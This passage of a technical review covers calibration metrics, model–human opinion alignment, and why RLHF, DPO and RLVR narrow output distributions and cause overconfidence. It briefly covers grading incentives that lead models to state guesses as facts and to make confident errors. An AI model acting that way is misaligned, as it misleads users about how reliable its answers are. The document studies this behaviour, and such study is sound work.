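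Bin width can change the ECE considerably. Suppose a model gives 61% on half of the questions and 79% on the rest, while 70% of people say yes to each question. With bins 20 points wide, all the questions fall in the 60% to 80% bin, where the average probability is 70%, so the ECE is 0. With bins 10 points wide, it is 0.09. But narrower bins add noise. If a calibrated model gives probabilities close to 50% for 100 answers, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.04 with one bin and 0.12 with ten bins of ten answers.

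In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show that reliability diagrams for the same three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, look drastically different with 9, 10 or 11 equal bins. A 2023 paper with the same short title quotes a review's warning that the choice of bins lets analysts "fudge results", on purpose or not.

Dimitriadis and colleagues let an algorithm choose the bins. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and puts each in its own bin. Whenever a bin has a lower frequency of rain than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two, until the frequencies no longer fall anywhere. For one leading European forecasting system, it merged all the forecasts between 40% and 81% into one bin, in which it rained 48% of the time. The researcher has no settings to adjust, so two people with the same data will get the same diagram.

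The decomposition also depends on how researchers group the forecasts. If a model gives a slightly different probability for every question, each group contains only one question, and resolution reaches its maximum even if the model chose its probabilities at random. If researchers instead put different probabilities in the same bin, the three parts don't add up exactly to the average score. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid both problems by using the merged bins. They replace each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin and call the resulting fall in the average score miscalibration. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a version of the same decomposition for tasks with many labels.

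For a question with several options, a researcher can draw a separate diagram for each option, treating it as a yes/no outcome. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate uncertainty bands that show how far a calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance, but their method assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand people answering one question provide only one test of whether the model gives good probabilities across questions, so resampling whole questions instead of individual answers would give more realistic bands.

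### Checking one question at a time

Errors on different questions can cancel when researchers pool them. Suppose a post-trained model gives 80% to the leading answer on both political and everyday questions, while people split 65/35 on the political ones and 95/5 on the everyday ones. With equal numbers of each, the leading answer's average share is 80%, so the diagram shows a single point on the diagonal even though the model is 15 points off on every question. The same thing happens with A, which has perfect reliability but is 30 points off on every question.

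Weather forecasters can't easily avoid this problem. Nobody can rerun Tuesday to see whether a 30% chance of rain was right, so forecasters have to pool that forecast with those for similar days. In a survey, a thousand people answer the same question. The share who give each answer is, within sampling error, the probability the model should have assigned, so a researcher can check the model's calibration question by question.

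Charpentier and Fernandes Machado provide the formula that makes this useful. They split the loss into miscalibration, information lost because the model gives the same forecast in different cases, and uncertainty that would remain even with the right probability for each case. Here each question is a case:

| Model | Miscalibration | Lost information | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
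| B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.0324 | 0 | 0.16 |

Measuring the lost information normally requires an estimate of the true probabilities, perhaps from a more powerful model, but survey shares provide one directly. Miscalibration and lost information together equal the squared gap between the model's probability and the public's share, averaged over questions, which is 0.09 for A and 0.0324 for C. With only 100 respondents per question, sampling error in the human shares would add 0.0016, which researchers can subtract.

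Baan and colleagues show that pooled and question-by-question results can differ widely. They rescaled the probabilities of a classifier on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human votes per item. The classifier's ECE, measured against the majority vote, fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, so the ECE alone would overstate the improvement. After rescaling, fewer predictions were badly wrong, but fewer were almost exactly right too.

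Selecting cases can also change pooled calibration. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictions its model made with 80–90% confidence were correct 92% of the time. When the model chose the highest-scoring of 32 responses, predictions in the same range were correct only 78% of the time, because choosing the highest score favours responses that the model overrates. This result concerns confidence in answers, but selection matters for opinions too. Many benchmarks keep only the most contested survey questions, and a model calibrated across the full survey may be overconfident on those.

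Significance tests are another way to check each question. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* applied them to an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and rejected the hypothesis that its answers matched human answers on a large majority of questions for every group. The size of the gap is more informative than the number of rejections, because with enough respondents a test will reject a model that is only one point off.

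### When extra sharpness is earned

If 80% of people say yes to a question and a model has no information about who is answering, the best probability it can give for a yes is 80%. A sharper prediction would be less accurate. Sharper predictions help only when the model has information that distinguishes one respondent from another.

Suppose the public is evenly split on a question because 80% of younger people and 20% of older people say yes, and the two groups are the same size. A model that is not given the respondent's age should forecast 50%, for a Brier loss of 0.25. If it is given the age, it can forecast 80% or 20%, and the loss falls to 0.16. These are the same figures as for A and B, with age groups in place of questions. Pohle proves more generally that if one forecast contains all the information in another and more, its resolution is at least as high.

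A model that is unsure of a respondent's age group should give a less extreme forecast than one that knows it. Suppose the model has to guess the age group from other details and is right three times in four. When it guesses "younger", the chance of a yes is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. Forecasting 65% or 35%, depending on the guess, gives a loss of 0.2275, slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If the model instead treats its guess as certain and forecasts 80% or 20%, its resolution and reliability error are both 0.0225. They cancel, so the loss is 0.25, the same as if the model had ignored the details. A researcher who looked only at the total loss might conclude that the model had learned nothing about the respondents.

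Something similar could happen when a prompt describes a respondent as a 60-year-old conservative from Texas. The description is evidence about that person's views, but people who fit it still disagree. A model that always gives the stereotypical answer is using the description but relying on it too much. Researchers can test whether the descriptions help by swapping them between respondents. If the loss rises, the descriptions were helping. If the loss doesn't change and the answers stay just as concentrated, the model's sharpness comes from something else.

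A model may also be right to become sharper even when it has no information about the respondent. Suppose 95% of people agree on a question and post-training moves a model from 60/40 to 93/7. Its entropy is much lower, but its answers are also much closer to the public's. Lower entropy after training is a warning sign, but we have to compare the new distribution with people's answers to tell whether the model got worse.

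### Undeserved credit for flat forecasts

A flat distribution can seem to match a group of people whose answers happen to be evenly divided. The KL divergence of a uniform guess from a group's answers is

KL(q‖u) = ln k − H(q)

where k is the number of options, u is the uniform distribution, and H(q) is the entropy of the group's answers. Nothing else about the group matters. If a model's answers are nearly uniform, ranking groups by how well they match the model is therefore much the same as ranking them by entropy.

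Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared their 43 models with US states and with the groups in opinion surveys, and found that the models consistently seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. This offers a simpler explanation for the earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic, and poorly represented people who were widowed or over 65. On those surveys, the well-matched groups had the answers closest to uniform among groups of their kind, and the widowed and over-65s had the answers furthest from it. Any newer model that gives near-uniform answers could also seem to match such groups best.

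Mongolia's second place in the OLMo 3.1 32B ranking by Liu and colleagues is a recent case. The model gave a single distribution for each question, whichever country it was compared with, so every difference in the ranking came from the countries' own answers. The table shows how much of each score the model earned beyond a uniform guess:

| Country | Model's score | Uniform guess | Share of the possible improvement |
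|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The last column shows the model's gain over a uniform guess as a share of the largest possible gain. The model's scores for the United States and Mongolia are almost equal, but its answers are much more informative about American opinion. The share becomes unstable when the uniform guess is close to perfect, so it is better to report the uniform score as well.

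Liu and colleagues correct the ranking differently, by mixing the verbalized distribution with the model's token probabilities. Mongolia then falls from second place to tenth for OLMo, and by an average of 11.3 places across six models. The Netherlands and Germany rise by 15.2 and 12.2 places. To check the scores, they compared them with how well the models answered questions about everyday life in 11 of the countries. The mixed distribution's scores tracked this knowledge better than the verbalized distribution's in 10 of 12 comparisons.

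That is some evidence for the correction, but 11 countries is a small sample. The token probabilities are also very concentrated, so mixing them in moves the model away from any country with evenly divided answers, whether or not the model has accurate information about that country. Subtracting the uniform score removes the credit for flatness more directly.

### The figures a study should report

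A study of how post-training changed a model's spread should report at least a proper score, a measure of reliability, the model's entropy next to people's, and the results for a uniform guess. When many people have answered each question, the best measure of reliability is the distance between the model's distribution and theirs on each question, averaged over all questions. When each case has only one answer, as in forecasting, researchers have to pool cases into bins. They should use the merged bins, or at least try several sets of bins.

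None of these figures is enough alone, as the example survey shows. Distance in the table is total variation distance. The normalized entropy of people's answers is 0.72.

| Model | Brier loss | Distance from people, by question | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the uniform guess) | 0.250 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.160 | 0 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.192 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| B with its answers reversed | 0.520 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

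C's Brier loss falls between those of the uniform guess and the true shares, but it doesn't show what is wrong with C's answers. The distance gives the size of each model's error but not its direction. The entropy shows that A is too flat and C too concentrated. The reversed answers in the last row affect the distance but not the entropy.

Comparing average entropy can also mislead. If people are nearly unanimous on half of the questions and evenly split on the rest, a model with the same middling entropy on every question could match their average. Baan and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute difference in entropy on each item. On that measure, the rescaled classifier still differed from people by 0.21, down from 0.30.

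Researchers can distinguish several outcomes by using the same readout to measure a model's entropy and its distance from people's answers before and after post-training. If both fall, the extra sharpness was at least partly justified. If the distance rises instead, researchers can fit a single temperature on some of the questions and apply it to the others. If this brings the distance back to its earlier level, the model has kept its information about people's opinions but become overconfident. If the distance stays high, the model has errors that a simple rescaling can't fix.

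## Why post-training narrows the distribution

Log loss is strictly proper, so pretraining favours a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with an average reward, which favours the best-rated answers. Some of the narrowing follows from this change by simple algebra. The evidence is weaker for other proposed causes in the data and the grading.

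### Reward alone favours a single answer

Let π_i be the probability that a model gives answer i, and let r_i be the reward for that answer. The expected reward is

E[r] = Σ π_i r_i

The expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers. Moving one percentage point of probability from an answer with a reward of 0.3 to one with a reward of 0.5 adds 0.002, however much probability has already moved. Since the gain never shrinks, the expected reward is highest when the best-rated answer has all the probability.

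Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an example in which 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A reward model that represents these raters perfectly will score the first response slightly higher. A language model trained only to maximize this score will then always give that response, so the minority view can disappear even with a perfect reward model. The linear score encourages forecasters to exaggerate for the same reason.

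If two answers tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability between them gives the same expected reward, so the final split depends on how training proceeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training favours whichever answer the model already produces more often, because that answer gets more feedback.

A simple model with one adjustable score per answer shows how training can narrow the distribution. Each training step changes an answer's score in proportion to π_i(r_i − r̄), where π_i is the answer's probability, r_i is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20% and receive a reward of 1, while wrong answers make up the other 20% and receive 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the scores of the two correct answers rise in proportion to 0.12 and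 0.04. The more common answer's score rises three times as fast, although both answers receive the same reward.

### The KL penalty and the distribution it leads to

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π_i r_i − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_i ln(π_i / π_ref,i) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

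π*_i = π_ref,i exp(r_i/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. For any distribution π, substituting the formula for π* gives

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/β) Σ π_i r_i + ln Z = ln Z − J(π)/β

Z doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when KL(π‖π*) is lowest. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions match, so π* is the only optimum.

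Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*_A / π*_B = (π_ref,A / π_ref,B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

Developers usually find the reward gap by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A to B is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). If 60% prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The table shows how often the optimal model then answers A.

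| Reference model (A/B) | β | Odds multiplied by | Optimal probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |
| 60/40 | 1 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 40/60 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |

The model's answers in the first row match the raters' preferences only because the reference model is evenly split and β is 1. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real reference model is never uniform over responses.

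In the second row, a 60% majority among raters becomes a model that answers A 98% of the time. Switching from an even split to always answering A raises the expected reward by 0.20. The penalty for switching is β ln 2, which is 0.69 when β is 1 and 0.07 when β is 0.1, so the gain exceeds the penalty only at the smaller β. Sampling at a temperature of 10 would still recover the raters' split, turning the 98% back into 60%.

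The third row is the most troubling for contested questions. The reference and reward models both match the raters, but the optimum counts the majority's lead twice. The same happens with three answers. If both models match the 50/30/20 split on the clock question, the optimum with β at 1 is 65.8/23.7/10.5. With β at 0.1, it is about 99.6% for standard time and 0.4% for daylight saving time, and a sample of 1,000 simulated respondents would probably include nobody who wants to keep changing the clocks.

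In the last row, the reference model leans the wrong way and training moves it to an even split. The extra spread comes from two opposing errors, so a rise in entropy wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned how divided people are.

These examples assume that raters choose the response they agree with. In practice, they compare written responses, and someone who wants permanent daylight saving time may still prefer a clear, fair answer that favours standard time. If raters rewarded all three positions equally, the multiplying factor would be 1 and the reference model's split would stay the same at any β. The effect on opinion spread therefore depends heavily on whether raters judge the position or the quality of the response.

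Even tiny reward gaps matter when β is small. The 51/49 preference corresponds to a gap of 0.04. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, that gap raises the first response's probability to 60% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.01. An error of 0.04 in the reward model would have the same effect, and could favour either response.

Values of β are hard to compare between studies because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. The effect of a given β also depends on the base model. Dymetman calculates that, with a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for others, reaching 90% correct requires a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

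Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum. If many raters compare a pair and 60% prefer A, DPO's loss is lowest at the odds in the table. But if only one rater compares the pair, the preference in the data is 100%, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model's odds for the preferred answer grow. The end of training and conflicting pairs elsewhere in the data keep those odds from growing indefinitely.

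*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. This is correct but offers little protection, because that probability can be tiny. In the 60/40 example, with an even reference and β at 0.01, answer B keeps a probability of about 2 in a billion billion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* more cautiously describes the penalty as opposing collapse and needing careful tuning.

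### Is the direction of the divergence to blame?

Pretraining minimizes the forward KL divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i / π_i), where p is the distribution of the training text and π is the model's distribution. Forward KL averages over p, so it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason base models keep some probability on everything in that text.

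Reverse KL, Σ π_i ln(π_i / p_i), is an average over the model's own outputs. It heavily penalizes the model for producing outputs that are rare in the target, but much less for missing outputs that the target includes. Suppose the target has two separate peaks and the model can form only one. Minimizing reverse KL puts the model's peak over one of the target's, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that this stretching may give more probability to poor outputs.

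The common account of mode collapse starts from the proof above. Training with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), so one would expect the model to settle on one peak. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, call this the root cause of lost diversity in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also criticizes the field's reliance on reverse KL.

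GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the two-peak picture applies when a model can't match its target. A flexible enough model can match it, and both divergences are then 0. A language model choosing among three option letters can represent any split between them, so reverse KL doesn't favor dropping a peak.

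On their account, the collapse is already present in π*, the distribution that the objective defines as best. They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the rewards differ by 0.1, π* makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A model that gives only that answer has effectively optimized the objective, so a better training algorithm wouldn't restore the other one.

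GX-Chen and colleagues also work out what happens when developers reverse the penalty itself and use KL(π_ref‖π). The optimum becomes

π_i = β π_ref,i / (Λ − r_i)

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to the 60/40 preference, starting from an even reference.

| β | Probability of A, reverse KL penalty | Probability of A, forward KL penalty |
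|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | Almost exactly 100% | 98.8% |

With either penalty, the distribution is concentrated when β is small, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that the penalty's strength matters more than its direction. But the direction still affects rare answers. When β is 0.01, the forward penalty leaves B with a probability of 1.2%, enough to appear in a sample of 1,000, while the reverse penalty leaves it with almost none.

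The limited evidence from training also suggests that the direction of the KL penalty has some effect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL while training a small Qwen model on mathematics and got better results with reverse KL. It suggests that forward KL kept the model's entropy higher than was useful for mathematics, where problems have one right answer. Higher entropy might be an advantage on questions people disagree about.

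Part of the argument in *Beyond Mode Collapse* also supports the rival account. Li and colleagues show that without a bonus for entropy, the target puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, so minimizing forward KL towards it would also produce a collapsed model. Their training method changes both the target and the measure of distance from it, so its better results don't establish which change helped.

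### Several correct answers with the same reward

RLVR typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Two correct answers therefore earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 9% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and fails the other 90%. As β approaches 0, the optimal policy's rates approach 90% for the first method and 10% for the second.

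GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to have high probability. Dymetman treats the same distribution as the ideal because it removes the errors and changes nothing else. Dymetman's standard seems better suited to contested questions. If a base model correctly reflected a 50/30/20 split, forcing it to give the three answers equal probability would be a mistake.

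Dymetman argues that collapse happens because real models often can't reach this ideal. A model can concentrate on one correct output by learning only the next token at each step, but to keep the right proportions across many correct outputs, it has to coordinate its probabilities wherever those outputs diverge. If it can't, training with a small β favors reducing errors at the expense of those proportions.

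A toy experiment shows this narrowing. The outputs were sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was correct if its first and last symbols matched. The trained model generated the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it couldn't represent the ideal distribution over the nine correct sequences. It put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β was 0.1.

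At the smallest values of β, the model's total variation distance from the ideal distribution was about 0.67. Another model with the same limitation came within 0.37, so the limitation doesn't account for the whole gap. Dymetman also saw collapse at small β in a model that could represent the ideal distribution, which suggests that the path of training matters too. The experiment has only 27 possible outputs, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee about large models.

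The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of output. A model can easily represent any split among a few option letters, so the training target is the more likely cause when that split collapses. Long written answers are harder to produce in the right proportions, so the common concern about reverse KL may still be justified for them.

Some developers now leave out the KL penalty when training reasoning models because they think it restricts long chains of reasoning too much. The objective then doesn't favour any particular way of dividing probability among correct answers, and nothing offsets the tendency of training to reinforce answers the model already gives often.

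### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse". The formula for the odds predicts this collapse when the reference model is very lopsided. If the reference model gives A 99% and B 1%, and 60% of raters prefer B, the optimal model with β = 1 gives B only 1.5%.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. In both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward models' preferences were much less extreme.

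Length may explain much of this. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less likely. But a model can express support for standard time in thousands of ways, and the probability of that view is the sum of all their probabilities. A 99/1 split between two particular texts can therefore coexist with an even split between the views.

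After ordinary RLHF, the average KL divergence of the trained model's preferences from the reward model's was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Exaggerating the reward model's preferences can't explain figures this large, because a model that always chose the response with the higher reward would have a divergence of at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The trained models must often have given more probability to the response with the lower reward, presumably because the reference model did too.

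Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, define preference collapse more broadly. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it occurs when

π(y_w) / (π(y_w) + π(y_l)) > P(y_w ≻ y_l)

The left side is the preferred response's share of the model's probability, and the right side is the share of people who prefer it. A model that gives response A 69% when 60% of people prefer it meets this definition.

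The paper's experiments, however, test calibration on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Across four models trained with RLHF or DPO, the expected calibration error ranged from 14% to 20%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues propose that models trained to favour one response in a pair also come to favour one option letter, whether or not it is correct.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't compare the models' preferences with the shares of people that appear on the right-hand side of the inequality. They measure overconfidence, so its link to preference collapse remains a hypothesis. The four models also aren't a representative sample, because the researchers chose them partly for their poor calibration. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with different post-training because the official one was reasonably well calibrated in the same tests.

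### Raters who prefer confident or familiar text

The reward may favour narrow answers even if raters have no view on the question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, but does not measure this.

If raters do have such a bias, the formula for the odds shows that even a mild one could remove most of the hedging. Suppose 60% of them prefer "Americans want permanent standard time" to a response that describes the split, only because it sounds more decisive. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the optimum with β at 0.1 gives the decisive one 98%.

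A preference for typical text would work differently. Suppose raters find familiar phrasing easier to read, and the reward for each answer includes α ln π_ref,i, where α measures the strength of this preference. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref,i^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature of the reference model. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a 50/30/20 split becomes about 95/4/0.4, even though no rater cares which clock arrangement wins. This calculation assumes the bias and doesn't show that raters have it. The effect on opinions could also be weaker than in this example, because people can express an unusual view in familiar language.

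Raters disagree often enough for these effects to matter. Xiao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which trained raters disagreed with each other or with the researchers in 23% and 37% of comparisons. A 63/37 preference between two answers corresponds to a reward gap of 0.53. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model would favor the preferred answer over the other more than 99% of the time.

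### Grading that gives "I don't know" a zero

Kalai and colleagues propose benchmark scoring as another cause. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If errors aren't penalized, a model that answers "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70, while one that guesses scores about 76 and makes about 24 errors. Developers who choose the higher score will choose the model that never expresses uncertainty.

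*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the widely used benchmarks with this kind of grading. RLVR directly creates the same incentive to guess if its automatic check gives abstentions the same zero as errors. Kalai and colleagues give a straightforward proof that guessing is the best strategy under such grading. It is reasonable to infer that benchmarks push developers towards models that guess, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how large the effect is. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

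The argument explains why models state guesses as facts, which isn't the same as having a narrow distribution. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, without expressing doubt about any of them.

The clock question has no correct option, so binary grading could affect the spread of a model's opinions only indirectly. This would happen if a model that learns to commit to one answer on factual questions does the same on contested ones.

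### Telling the causes apart

| Proposed cause | Support | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on examples that all give similar answers | Derived from log loss | Narrowing before any reward training |
| Reward gaps that a small β magnifies | Derived, assuming training reaches the optimum | Movement towards the raters' majority |
| A lopsided reference model | Derived; lopsidedness measured between pairs of texts | Minority answers that stay rare even when raters like them |
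| Failure to keep long outputs in proportion | Qualitative argument and a toy experiment | More collapse in long answers than in option letters |
| Preference collapse that spreads to option letters | Overconfidence measured; the link conjectured | Strong preferences for one letter, right or wrong |
| Raters who prefer confident text | Bias conjectured; its effect derived | Less hedging, even when raters have no view |
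| Raters who prefer familiar text | Bias conjectured; its effect derived | Movement towards the reference model's top answer |
| Zero credit for "I don't know" | Incentive derived; its influence on training conjectured | More guessing on questions with an answer key |

Ziaei's results for Tülu 3 fit the first row best, because nearly all of the loss of spread happened during SFT. The reward argument may still be right about the optimum, but it can't explain a loss that happened before DPO. DPO barely changed the spread, perhaps because it stopped well short of its optimum or because its training pairs contained few differences of opinion.

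Researchers with access to the reward model could test the reward argument more directly. If reinforcement learning reaches the optimum, the log odds of answer A over answer B to the same question should change by exactly (r_A − r_B)/β. Comparing the predicted and actual changes across many contested questions would show how much of the narrowing during RLHF comes from the objective itself.

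## Effects on questions with a checkable answer

When questions have an answer key, researchers can test directly whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most studies that compared a base model with its post-trained version this way found that post-training made the model overconfident. They differ on the size of the effect and on which stage of training causes it.

### The GPT-4 plot and later tests

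The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and drew a reliability diagram from its probabilities for the option letters. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high.

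The plot shows token probabilities, which after RLHF may reflect a choice of reply more than a belief. It also covers only one model and one benchmark, and developers have rarely published similar results since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the before-and-after evidence therefore comes from open models, which are usually much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

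*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a test like OpenAI's on six pairs of open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Post-training raised average accuracy by about five percentage points, but it also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.22. ECE rose least for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, and most for Gemma 3 4B, from 0.062 to 0.421. The post-trained Gemma model got 58% of the questions right, and at that accuracy, a model that was completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of about 0.42. Brier loss also rose in all six pairs, so the extra accuracy didn't make up for the overconfidence.

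The effect also appears when models write out their answers instead of choosing an option letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and used another model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any format.

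Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the argument that a miscalibrated base model could still lower its log loss by rescaling its probabilities. But to rescale the probability of a whole answer, the model has to be able to predict which answer it will reach before it starts writing. A model that reasons step by step often can't, and the researchers found that base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned first. Comparing a base model's immediate answers with an assistant's reasoned ones may therefore make an effect of reasoning look like an effect of post-training.

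### Errors made with near certainty

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models are wrong when they are almost certain, which an average such as ECE doesn't show. It tests five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short factual questions. It counts a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. For an answer of n tokens, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the token probabilities.

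The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061. Each post-trained model made 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. One error was that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. Asking again would often not have exposed the mistake, since the post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of these cases. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

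Confident errors increased tenfold in Mistral-Nemo-12B because more answers were above the threshold (5,326, up from 1,746) and a larger share of those answers were wrong (11%, up from 3%). Across the five pairs, this share rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. The share is a better guide to overconfidence than the raw count, which would also rise if a model simply became surer of everything it knew.

The threshold of 0.95 is less strict than it sounds. If each token in a four-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.81, so even a calibrated model could be wrong more than 5% of the time. The measure also depends on how a model phrases its answers. One version of Mistral-7B made 186 confident errors before SFT and only 13 after it, largely because it had started to answer in sentences. A sentence can be worded in many ways, which lowers the average token probability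 even if the model is certain of the fact.

The paper's figures also conflict with one another. In its main table, Qwen3-8B goes from 50 confident errors to 1,768 after post-training, but in a breakdown by dataset, the same pair of models goes from 92 to 924. Post-training lowers accuracy in every pair in the main table but raises it in every pair the breakdown covers. All the tables show a large increase in confident errors, so the direction of the effect seems secure, but the multiples of 10 and 35 are too uncertain to quote as precise results. They also come from fairly small models answering trivia questions, many of them obscure, and a larger model would know more of the answers.

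### Which part of post-training does the damage

Huang and colleagues also followed the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 through its training. Its answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the changes.

| Stage | Answers above the threshold | Confident errors | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
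| After SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

Every stage made the model more confident and its confident answers less reliable. But each stage also used different training examples, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from the method and how much from the data.

*Know When You're Wrong* removes this difference by training one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data separately with SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a question against one another. On classification tasks, confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. On tasks with free-form answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

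| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It depends only on the order of the confidences, not on their levels.

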